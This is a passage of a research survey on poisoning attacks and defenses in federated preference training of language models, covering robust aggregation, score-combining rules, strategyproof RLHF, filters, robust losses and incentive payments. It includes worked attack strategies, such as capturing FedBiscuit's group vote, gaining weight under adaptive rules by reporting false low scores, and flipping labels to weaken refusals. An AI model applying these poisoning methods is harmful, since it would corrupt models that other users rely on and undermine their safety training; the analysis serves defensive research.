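The guarantee for the mean no longer holds once a client can alter its upload, because A is then unbounded and a single client can move the average anywhere.

Robust rules limit this damage to ρξ, but an attacker can cause damage up to that limit. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, reports that Krum and the median can effectively stop crude attacks such as random noise or reversed updates. It also describes a subtler attack, A Little Is Enough, in which the malicious uploads stay close to the honest ones. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the honest values of some parameter follow a normal distribution. The attackers all upload a value 0.29 standard deviations above the honest mean. About 31 of the 80 honest clients have even higher values, so 51 of the 100 clients are at or above the attackers'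 value, and the median moves to it. The shift is small, but the attackers can repeat it in every round, and it is larger when honest clients differ more from one another.

Attackers don't have to coordinate. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) bypassed eight defenses on image classifiers using clients that altered their updates independently.

An operator therefore has to know which threat to expect. If users can only press buttons in an unmodified app, averaging with capped dataset sizes may be adequate, particularly when tastes vary widely. If companies run their own training software, plain averaging offers no protection, and each upload needs some limit even if that reduces accuracy. Limiting the length of updates would be a compromise, since it makes A finite again without discarding any client.

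### Learning the weights

Instead of removing suspected attackers and treating everyone else equally, a server could adjust each client's weight during training. FedLAW, which Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, does this by minimizing

Σ w_i f_i(θ)

over both the model θ and the weights w_i, where f_i is client i's loss. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number of clients may have a weight above zero.

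In each round, clients send gradients, the server makes a trial update, and clients report their losses and gradients on the trial model. The server raises a client's weight if the client's gradient agrees with the current weighted average and lowers it if the reported loss is high. It then keeps the largest weights, sets the others to zero and updates the model.

Parsa and colleagues tested this with 200 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, when 40% of clients flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, while the best alternative, Bulyan (a combination of Krum and the median), reached 62.2%. The data were uneven in a different way than in the work showing that robust rules struggle with diverse clients, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The images were divided among ten groups, each consisting mostly of one class, so an honest client had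 many others like it. In the extreme case of Peng and colleagues, each honest client was the only one with its class. Preference data could resemble either case, depending on whether unusual users have others like them.

FedLAW's reliance on loss is a concern for preferences. Clients whose users disagree with the majority have a high loss on the shared model because of that disagreement, so FedLAW would tend to reduce their weight. A malicious client could report a falsely low loss, as it could in FedBiscuit. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for clients that falsify both losses and gradients, but their experiments cover only image classification. FedLAW also needs clients to respond twice per round, which is demanding for phones.

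### Separate policies that vote

Tests on reinforcement learning are closer to FedRLHF, where clients upload changes to a policy. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong first attack existing defenses by changing the direction of the combined update as much as possible, not just its length. They used simulated control tasks with 30 clients, 30% of them malicious. On a pole-balancing task, FedPG-BR, an aggregation rule designed for reinforcement learning, scored the maximum of 500 without an attack and 101.4 with it. When the attackers could see only their own updates, it scored 242.6. On a spacecraft-landing task, the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

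Their defense divides the clients into groups, usually five, by hashing client IDs. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregator, and the policies vote on every action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the system takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the proposed actions. With this defense, FedPG-BR scored 500 again under the same attack, and the defense still worked when 40% of clients were malicious.

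The proof explains only part of this success. It assumes that one malicious client can corrupt its whole group, so even when all five groups agree, it covers at most two malicious clients. The experiment had nine, which could easily have reached every group. The robust rule inside each group must therefore have provided much of the protection, and voting did fail when the groups used plain averaging.

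The clients in these experiments were also much alike. The diversity test added only a little random noise to their rewards, so they differed far less than people who want opposite answers. Fang and colleagues leave out attackers who manipulate rewards because they consider this often impractical, but in FedRLHF any user can manipulate them by giving false feedback.

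## Is it safer to combine rewards or votes than model updates?

Combining scores is safer than combining model updates in one respect, because a server can reject any score outside a fixed range. A malicious client can then move the average of n scores by at most 1/n of that range, while one altered update can move an average of models by any amount. But this protection depends on the rule for combining scores, and some rules designed for fairness give one client control over the result. Nobody appears to have tested attacks on combined rewards in federated preference training. The available evidence comes from federated training with honest clients, theory about pooled RLHF with several labelers, and attacks on classifiers.

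### Groups that score answers

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studied a design in which the language model stays on the server and clients return only scores.

1. The model answers a batch of questions, and the server sends the answers to every client.
2. Each client represents a group of people. It scores the answers with PluralLLM, a small model that predicts the group's opinions from a few private examples.
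3. The server combines the scores for each answer into one reward.
4. The server updates the language model with PPO.

As in FedBis, an attacker can only favor answers that the model already writes. But the clients first train PluralLLM with federated averaging, which still relies on model updates, and a malicious client could poison it at that stage.

The experiment used Gemma-2B and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. Each client was a country. In one task, the model ranked the answer options, and each country's score measured how well that ranking matched the country's own, with more weight on the top places. The table shows the results for four ways of combining the scores. The fairness index is 1 when all countries get the same score.

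| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Before this training, the model averaged 0.50, with 0.41 for the worst-served country. Plain averaging did best for the worst-served country, although differences of a few hundredths may be chance. Srewa and colleagues instead report that adaptive weights did best for that country, but the figure they give, 0.61, is the average over all countries.

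The follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), gives stronger evidence for adaptive weights. It tested three models on the Pew data and on a survey of demographic groups in the United States. When Gemma ranked options for the Pew questions, the worst-served country scored 0.46 with adaptive weights, 0.42 with the minimum and 0.36 with the average. It had scored 0.43 before training, so averaging left it worse off. The advantage of adaptive weights was less consistent on the American survey, where the minimum served the worst-off group slightly better for two of the three models.

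Neither evaluation included an attacker. Every client's scores reflected the survey answers of its country or group, and the 2025 paper leaves tests with more adversarial preferences to future work.

### One attacker among five clients

An example shows what an attacker could do under each rule. Five clients score answers X and Y between 0 and 1. Four honest clients give X scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and Y scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70. The fifth client, the attacker, wants the model to write Y.

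| Rule | Reward for X if the attacker gives it 0 | Reward for X if the attacker gives it 1 | Reward for Y if the attacker gives it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Under the minimum, the attacker can veto any answer by scoring it 0, which makes the reward 0 regardless of the other scores. Under the maximum, the attacker can raise any answer to the top. The average moves by a fifth of any change in the attacker's score. The median stays within the range of the honest scores.

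Training depends on which answer gets the higher reward. If the attacker gives X a 0 and Y a 1, Y wins under the first three rules, and X wins only under the median. Under the average, a malicious fraction δ of clients can reverse any honest lead smaller than δ/(1 − δ). If one client in five is malicious, the attack can reverse a lead of up to 0.25, which is more than the honest lead of about 0.09 here. If one in a hundred is malicious, it can reverse a lead of only about 0.01.

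When most clients have no opinion on a subject, the median excludes the views of the few who care about it, as it does with model updates. Srewa and colleagues did not test the median.

### Adaptive weights favor clients that report low scores

The adaptive rule gives more influence to clients that the model has served badly so far. It measures this by h, a running average of the scores that each client has reported, and sets the weight of client g to

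α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_j)/0.1).

With n clients and scores r_g, the combined reward is log((1/n) Σ exp(α_g r_g)). The server uses the plain average instead if the fairness index reaches a threshold, which is 0.9 in the first paper and 0.99 in the second.

An attacker can gain weight by pretending that the model serves it badly. Suppose four honest clients score every answer 0.8. The attacker gives 0.6 to the half of the answers that suit it and 0 to the rest, so its running average is 0.3. The fairness index is about 0.89, low enough to keep the adaptive rule active in both versions, and the attacker gets 97% of the total weight. Raising the attacker's score from 0 to 0.6 increases the reward by about 0.147, while lowering all four honest clients' scores from 0.8 to 0 would reduce it by only 0.004.

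This calculation follows from the published formulas, and nobody has reported such an attack. The attacker's advantage would also change during training, because honest clients would report lower scores and gain weight as the model got worse for them. But the rule gives the same weight to a neglected country and a client pretending to be one. A temperature above 0.1 would limit how much weight either could gain.

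### Measured attacks on combined predictions

The closest attack experiments come from classification, where clients can share predictions instead of models. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) describes a design in which each client sends class probabilities for every item in a public dataset. This restricts attackers, because even a Byzantine client has to send valid probabilities.

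This restriction does not make the combined prediction safe. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) let 4 of 17 clients send any probabilities they liked. The table shows accuracy under the worst of six attacks on two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on news articles sorted by topic. DeepSet-TM is a small neural network that the server trains to combine predictions while simulated attackers try to mislead it.

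| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |

Using the median or trimmed mean instead of the average raised accuracy by at most about six points. Under one of the milder attacks, the average beat the median by 6 to 13 points. DeepSet-TM did much better, but the server needed a tenth of the training data, with correct labels, to train it. For preferences, the operator would first have to decide whose labels are correct.

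Dhasade and colleagues also explain that an accurate estimate of the average can still pick the wrong class. If honest clients give two classes average probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, an estimate of 0.49 and 0.50 is off by only 0.01 but reverses their order. They prove that the trimmed mean keeps the honest clients' choice if its lead is at least a certain multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities. With 17 clients, the multiple is about 1.8 for one attacker and 5.6 for four. If σ is 0.15, the guarantee requires a lead of 0.28 against one attacker and 0.84 against four, but preferences are often much closer than that.

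### Why a labeler might lie

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who lie to get a model that suits them better, rather than to damage it. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Their work is theoretical, and they pool the feedback but keep track of who gave it.

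A simple example shows that ordinary RLHF is not strategyproof. Answer A scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, say accuracy and warmth. Answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The first labeler cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth.

| | First labeler | Second labeler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, true value | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A, if the first labeler claims to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
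| B, if the first labeler claims to dislike warmth | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Honest reports lead to A. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, B wins. The liar's true satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the total across labelers falls from 1 to 0.75. If the second labeler values both qualities equally, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the worst-off labeler's satisfaction.

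In the worst case, one dishonest labeler among many can do almost unlimited damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which one labeler slightly prefers an answer that is useless to everyone else. That answer also has a quality that nobody cares about, but the labeler claims to value it enormously. The example depends on the honest labelers' preferences being so weak that, combined, they only match this false claim. A server could block this version of the attack by scaling every labeler's preferences to the same strength.

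Annotators can exaggerate through ordinary comparisons too. A labeler who prefers B 80% of the time can pick it every time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will estimate a much stronger preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that when labelers can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a vote. This supports using votes instead of scores, at least against people who exaggerate.

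### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any fully strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to the theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three different options and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must always get their way.

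Their own method avoids this limit by adding the assumption that a policy can adjust each quality of its answers independently of the others. It also assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known qualities. The method has five steps.

1. For each labeler, find the reward weights that best explain their comparisons. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, a range of weights that probably includes the true ones. More comparisons make it smaller.
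3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's range and take the median for each quality separately. Repeat this for every possible choice to get all the medians that the data allow.
4. Judge each policy by the median that is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy that does best on this pessimistic measure.

Suppose first that the server knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Because a policy can adjust each quality independently, only the sign of each median matters. The best policy maximizes qualities with a positive median and minimizes those with a negative one. A labeler who likes warmth gains nothing by lying if the median for warmth is positive. If the median is negative, their own weight is already above it, so raising that weight doesn't change the median. Claiming to dislike warmth can only hurt them. The first labeler in the earlier example gained by exaggerating a weight, but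 a median depends only on which side of it each weight lies.

With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so a lie may still pay. The gain is at most of order

Õ(κ√(d/n)),

where d is the number of qualities, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. κ measures how poorly a labeler's comparisons cover the answers that different policies might give. Theory about RLHF usually needs good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to almost any policy, so this guarantee needs coverage of all of them.

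### What it costs in quality

Compared with the policy that gives labelers the highest average satisfaction, the median method loses at most of order

Õ(√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)),

where κ* measures coverage of that best policy only. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average. It shrinks as the number of labelers grows, provided that opinions are spread fairly symmetrically. If 60% of labelers give a quality a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6 but the median remains −1 however many people take part. The median thus protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, including a minority that sincerely feels strongly.

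The second term comes from estimation errors and contains an extra factor of k. With ten times as many labelers, each must provide a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The question-answering data that Wu and colleagues used had 200 clients with about 1,300 comparisons each. That makes k/√n about 5.5, before multiplying by √d, so the bound would hardly guarantee anything. The actual loss could be far smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

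Language models also probably do not meet the assumptions. An answer cannot be very short and very detailed at once, so a policy cannot adjust those qualities independently. A federated version would need another change, because each labeler in the theory gets a fixed set of comparisons. Federated clients choose their own prompts and could deliberately choose ones that leave most qualities uncovered.

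### Strategic labelers and saboteurs

A strategic labeler wants the model to serve their own preferences, while a saboteur wants to make it worse for others. Strategyproofness removes the strategic labeler's reason to lie, but a saboteur may not have to lie. Someone who wants the model to explain how to make a bomb can honestly mark that answer as better. The method then counts the saboteur's preference like any other in the total satisfaction it is meant to maximize.

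The median still offers some protection, because a minority of malicious labelers cannot move any weight outside the range of the honest labelers' weights. But the guarantee against lying only covers one labeler changing their report while all others stay the same, not an attacker with many fake accounts, which can shift the median just as real labelers would.

Other proposals also focus on people with something to gain. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give workers more influence or payment over time if they report truthfully. Payment would not deter a saboteur with other motives, and one who wanted influence could earn it with honest feedback and misuse it later. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the averaging in ordinary RLHF, such as choosing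 an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Saboteurs who hold most of the votes on a rare topic would still win.

### Capturing FedBiscuit's majority vote

FedBiscuit combines updates within each group of clients and then lets the groups' selectors vote. An attacker with a minority of clients could therefore win the vote by holding a majority in most of the groups. The worst-case calculation below is based on the design of Wu and colleagues, who did not test it against attackers.

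In one example, nine equally weighted clients are split into three groups of three. Honest clients prefer answer A in 80% of their comparisons, and four attackers flip all their labels. We assume that each selector picks the majority answer in its group.

| Attackers in each group | A's share in each group | Winner | Chance if the server groups clients at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 40%, 40%, 80% | B | 21% |
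| 2, 1, 1 | 40%, 60%, 60% | A | 64% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 20%, 60%, 80% | A | 14% |

When two of the groups have two attackers each, the attackers outnumber honest clients in both and win the vote by two selectors to one. A single selector trained on all nine clients would still prefer A, which has 53% of all the votes. Voting makes the result worse here because it doesn't account for how much more strongly the third group favors A than the other two favor B.

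The attackers would not normally end up in this arrangement if they reported their losses honestly. Because they have similar preferences, they would tend to choose the same selector, so three would fill one group and the fourth would be outnumbered in another. But two of them could falsely report that their loss is lowest on the first selector, and the other two could do the same for the second. Whether all four are placed in the groups they chose depends on which clients the server moves when a group is too full, which Wu and colleagues do not specify.

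Once the first two selectors favor B, honest clients could help keep them that way. All five honest clients would have their lowest loss on the third selector, but the groups must be equal in size, so the server would have to move two of them to the other groups. If the attackers kept reporting the same losses, each poisoned group would receive one honest client, and the attackers there would outnumber it.

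The share of clients that attackers need falls toward a third as the number of clients grows. With 53 clients in groups of 18, 18 and 17, they would need 10 in one of the larger groups and 9 in the smallest, or 36% of all clients. With 200 clients, they would need 68, or 34%. If clients were grouped at random, each group would typically contain about 23 of those 68 attackers, too few for a majority. Random grouping would therefore make this attack much harder, but the selectors would no longer represent different preferences, which was the reason for having groups.

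These thresholds apply to attackers who only flip labels. An attacker who fabricates unanimous votes for B and trains long enough to reach a margin of −6 can outweigh two honest clients with margins of 1.386, because their three margins average −1.08. Two such attackers in different groups would win the vote. Byzantine clients could do the same in groups of any size by uploading more extreme selectors. The vote does offer some protection, because one Byzantine client could control FedBis's single selector but would need a second attacker in another group to control FedBiscuit.

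## Can poisoned preferences be filtered out or down-weighted during training?

Filters and robust losses can reduce the damage from bad preferences, but only if the client runs them, and a malicious client can leave them out. Most robust losses are also designed for datasets in which a minority of labels are bad, whereas all of a malicious client's labels may be bad. The evidence on filters comes from federated DPO without deliberate attackers, the evidence on robust losses from pooled preference data, and the evidence on paying clients for good behavior from other federated tasks.

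### A safety filter on every device

Zhu and colleagues propose FedDetox, a defense that gives each client a small safety classifier. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, has 8 billion parameters and is too large for a phone, so they trained MobileBERT, which has 25 million, to imitate it on about 14,000 examples, 40% of them malicious. They corrected the labels of unsafe examples that Llama Guard had missed.

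The classifier checks each example's prompt before the example is used in training. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the client replaces the example with a new pair in which a standard refusal is labeled as preferred over the harmful answer.

In the federated DPO experiment described earlier, FedDetox reduced compliance with AdvBench requests from 30.8% to 14.0%, whereas discarding the flagged examples without adding refusals reduced it to 25.6%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding refusals, so FedDetox is as much safety training as it is a filter. Zhu and colleagues did not test having clients add the same refusals but keep the harmful pairs.

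The model complied with 94.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, slightly more than before training, so it did not become overcautious. Truthfulness recovered less well, with a TruthfulQA score of 38.9%, compared with 33.9% without the defense and 45.8% after training on clean data. The classifier learned to recognize dangerous prompts, so a false answer to an ordinary question would get past it.

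A classifier that reads only the prompt also cannot tell which of the two answers is harmful. In this experiment, the harmful pairs all favored the wrong answer. But an honest client might also hold pairs that correctly prefer a refusal, and a filter would gain nothing by replacing those.

Zhu and colleagues designed FedDetox for unintended poisoning, and its central weakness is that it relies on the client's cooperation. A malicious client can skip the filter and still send the server an adapter. A trusted execution environment, which is hardware that proves which program a device has run, could in principle enforce the filter. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) mention such hardware as a remedy for clients that misreport their work, but think it may be infeasible on phones.

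Honest clients that run the filter still offer some protection against malicious clients that don't. Suppose two malicious clients and eight honest ones each hold the same number of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which the honest clients haven't noticed. Without a filter, all ten train the model to comply. If the eight honest clients run FedDetox and it catches everything, 80% of the pairs on those requests favor refusing. But the filter doesn't produce opposing pairs when the attacker wants the model to praise a brand or refuse questions about lawyers.

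Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that individually harmless preference pairs can still weaken a model's refusals, so checking pairs one at a time cannot catch every attack.

### Losses that expect some wrong labels

Instead of filtering prompts, a client can use a loss that gives wrong labels less influence. The simplest version assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss as

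L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(a, b) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair that prefers a to b. The second term subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, remove suspicious pairs instead. They also assume that the share ε of corrupted pairs is known, but the attacker may change the answers as well as the labels, so their guarantees cover fabricated preferences. Their method alternates between fitting a reward model to the pairs it has kept and keeping the share 1 − ε of all pairs with the highest likelihood under that model. A reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data then learns the policy.

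The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features. If the data cover every kind of behavior well, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount almost proportional to ε. Under two weaker assumptions about coverage, this limit grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 0.01, those roots are 0.1 and about 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of features.

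R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced, does not need to know ε. It adds a separate correction c_i to the reward margin of each pair and charges a penalty of λ times its size. If the pair's margin is m, the best correction is

c_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

Substituting this into the loss shows that each pair's pull on the margin is at most λ. With λ = 0.1 and a margin of 4, a flipped label pulls less than 6 times as hard as a true one, instead of about 55 times.

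Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned reward is of order (s + q)/n, where n is the number of preference pairs, s the number of wrong labels and q the number of possible prompt-answer combinations. The error approaches zero with more data only if s grows more slowly than n. A malicious client that supplies a fixed share of the pairs violates this condition.

The proof also supports R3M less than it appears to. It sets the penalty so high that every correction c_i is zero, because increasing c_i lowers the average loss at a rate below 1/n but raises the penalty at a rate of 1/n. With zero corrections, R3M is the same as the ordinary loss, so the theorem shows that ordinary training tolerates a few wrong labels.

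The experiments provide better support. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on two public preference datasets without adding errors and used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge the answers. The model trained with R3M beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogues, compared with 59.9% for DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. R3M also did better than DPO when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of labels at random.

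Defenses are commonly tested on randomly flipped preference labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) simulates noise by mixing every preference with its reverse in the same proportion. An attacker would instead choose which labels to flip. The test of R3M closest to such an attack used simulated robots and flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in true reward. With about a quarter of the labels flipped, a running robot achieved 21% of the normal return with R3M and 9% without it, though results varied widely between runs.

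### When all the bad labels belong to one client

The earlier example of ten clients shows the effect of concentrating the wrong labels. Honest clients prefer answer A in 80% of comparisons, and two malicious clients flip all their labels. The table gives the share of votes for A that each method would learn, calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | All data pooled | An honest client alone | A label-flipping client alone |
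|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68% | 80% | 20% |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Trimming unlikely pairs, ε = 0.2 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

On pooled data, the corrected loss recovers the true share exactly, while trimming and R3M overshoot because they also treat honest votes for B as mistakes. But the 20% error rate holds only for the pooled data. Two of the ten clients have only wrong labels, and the other eight have none. In a label-flipping client's dataset, the few votes for A look like the errors, so each method strengthens that client's preference for the wrong answer.

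The corrected loss still works if clients take only one small step per round, which amounts to pooled training. With longer local training, it can do worse than the ordinary loss. If the two malicious clients fabricate unanimous votes for B, the shared preference reverses at a local training length of about 40 with the corrected loss, compared with about 260 with the ordinary loss. This happens because, under the corrected loss, unanimous votes keep pushing the margin with a strength of at least ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third, however extreme the margin becomes.

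R3M has the opposite effect in this example. Honest clients become so confident in A that a reversal would take a training length of more than 2 million. But the same mechanism favors whichever side has the majority of votes. On the rare topic where five attackers outnumbered four honest clients, A had 46.7% of the votes, and applying R3M to the pooled votes would reduce that to about 9%. A sincere minority would lose its influence in the same way.

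### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

In the follow-up to their work on efficient flipping attacks, Yang and colleagues introduce Trim-K, which removes the pairs whose labels would matter most if flipped, without judging any labels.

1. For each pair, compute the score s_i = β‖v_i‖, where v_i is the difference between the two answers' features.
2. Remove the K pairs with the highest scores.
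3. Run ordinary DPO on the rest.

Flipping a label reverses v_i without changing its length, so the attacker cannot alter a score this way. The defender does not need to know the attacker's target or which labels are wrong, but the guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flips. If K is too high, the defender discards clean data unnecessarily.

A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest scores. In the main experiment, where K was 48,000, the highest-scoring pair kept 9% of its weight, the middle pair of the K kept 30%, and the last kept almost all of it.

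The guarantee applies to log-linear policies whose parameters stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy during training. It covers flipped labels but not fabricated pairs. For N pairs in total, the gradient after the attack and trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

Δ = bias + K · s_(K+1) / (N − K).

Here s_(K+1) is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The second term bounds the effect of the surviving flips. The bias, which is the error from removing pairs, is at most (K · s_(K+1) + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores. The final parameters can move by at most Δ/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of Δ/μ. These limits hold for any length of training, but they can be loose because μ can be very small.

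Suppose there are ten pairs, two with a score of 1 and eight with a score of 0.1, and the attacker can flip two. Under ordinary DPO, the attacker can shift the gradient by up to 0.2. Trimming the two high-scoring pairs reduces this to 0.025, but removing them may itself shift the gradient by up to 0.22. In general, the limit calculated from the scores is never lower for Trim-K than for ordinary DPO, whose limit is S/N. The guarantee therefore bounds the damage but does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rank the methods.

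The methods were tested on the Stanford Human Preferences data with 30% of the labels flipped and K set to the exact number of flips. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the KL divergence from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018 with Trim-K and to 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K. This attack is the ideal case for the defense because Trim-K removes exactly the flipped pairs.

Trim-K did much less against flips chosen to move the model toward a specific target. Only 42% of those flips were among the highest-scoring pairs, so trimming lowered the flipped share of the data only from 30% to about 25%. A quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.118. The penalty accounted for more than 90% of the total reduction.

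In tests on three datasets, the versions of the defense with a penalty came closer to the clean policy than DPO did when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the loss of clean data and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the benefit. An attack by a small number of clients would often flip this few labels.

Of these methods, Trim-K would transfer most naturally to federated training, because it makes no difference whether the flips are spread evenly across clients or all belong to one. The server could announce a maximum score, and each client could drop its own pairs above it. If clients took one step per round and the server weighted them by dataset size, the guarantee would carry over. Nobody appears to have tested this. The server would need the clients' scores to choose the maximum, and a malicious client could misreport its own. For a neural network,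 the scores also change as the model changes. In the ten-client example, where every vote concerns the same two answers, all scores are equal, and trimming would on average leave A's share at 68%.

### Paying clients to agree with one another

Payments might discourage bad updates without requiring anyone to inspect the data. Witt and colleagues propose Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), which pays clients when their updates agree. The server reduces each client's adapter update to a list of signs, +1 where a parameter increased and −1 where it decreased. It then compares the lists of two clients i and j. For a parameter k, client i earns

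1[i and j have the same sign at k] − 1[i's sign at p equals j's sign at q],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and p and q are different parameters that the server picks at random. The second term subtracts agreement that would occur by chance. A client that uploads random signs, or the same sign everywhere, therefore earns nothing on average.

The theory assumes that every parameter has one correct direction, which all clients try to find. Suppose an honest client gets a sign wrong with probability α, and a share δ of clients reverse all their signs. If both signs are equally common, an honest client's expected payment per parameter is

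(1 − 2δ)(1/2 − 2α(1 − α)).

For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, an honest client gets 0.108 and a client that reverses its signs gets −0.108. Honest clients earn more as long as fewer than half of the clients collude. In an earlier method, Correlated Agreement, a client that reversed its signs could earn as much as an honest one, because the method rewarded any predictable relationship between two clients' reports.

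Witt and colleagues tested KFCA on federated instruction tuning in four fields, including medicine and programming, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Honest clients earned between 0.21 and 0.45, clients that reversed their signs earned between −0.37 and −0.46, and clients that uploaded zeros or random numbers earned about zero. Each client's data was a random sample of the same dataset, so honest clients had little reason to disagree.

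These payments would deter someone who joins to earn money, because a free rider gains nothing from skipping the work and a client that reverses its update is worse off than one that stays away. But a saboteur can accept the loss if they value damaging the model more than the payment. KFCA also does not protect the model directly, because the published algorithm averages every client's update regardless of what that client earned.

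A malicious client that attacks subtly might even be paid. Reversing every sign is a crude attack, but in experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues, clients that taught a model to refuse questions sent updates closer to the shared model than honest clients did. Under the payment formula, a client that reverses 5% of its signs and reports the rest honestly keeps 90% of its expected pay. Actual penalties may be steeper, since clients that replaced a quarter of their signs with random ones earned only about half the honest payment. No one has measured what a client would earn by training on flipped preferences.

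Assuming one correct direction can also penalize honest minorities. Koo and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness groups of equal size. On parameters that the two groups push in opposite directions, the formula gives both an expected payment of zero. If the split were 80 to 20, the smaller group would earn −0.108 per such parameter at α = 0.2, the same as if its members were attackers.

Witt and colleagues report that KFCA tolerates differences between clients' data. Honest clients still earned 0.039 on handwritten digits when the mix of digits was very uneven across clients, while a client that deviated earned −0.039. But those clients would agree on whether a digit was an 8, whereas people often disagree about which answer is better.

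Clients whose data cover unusual subjects face a milder version of the problem. Witt and colleagues note that the payment falls to zero when two clients' data have nothing in common, because neither can confirm the other's work. A legal clinic among hospitals could earn little for knowledge that only it can contribute. If it left, an attacker might become the only client with data on legal questions.
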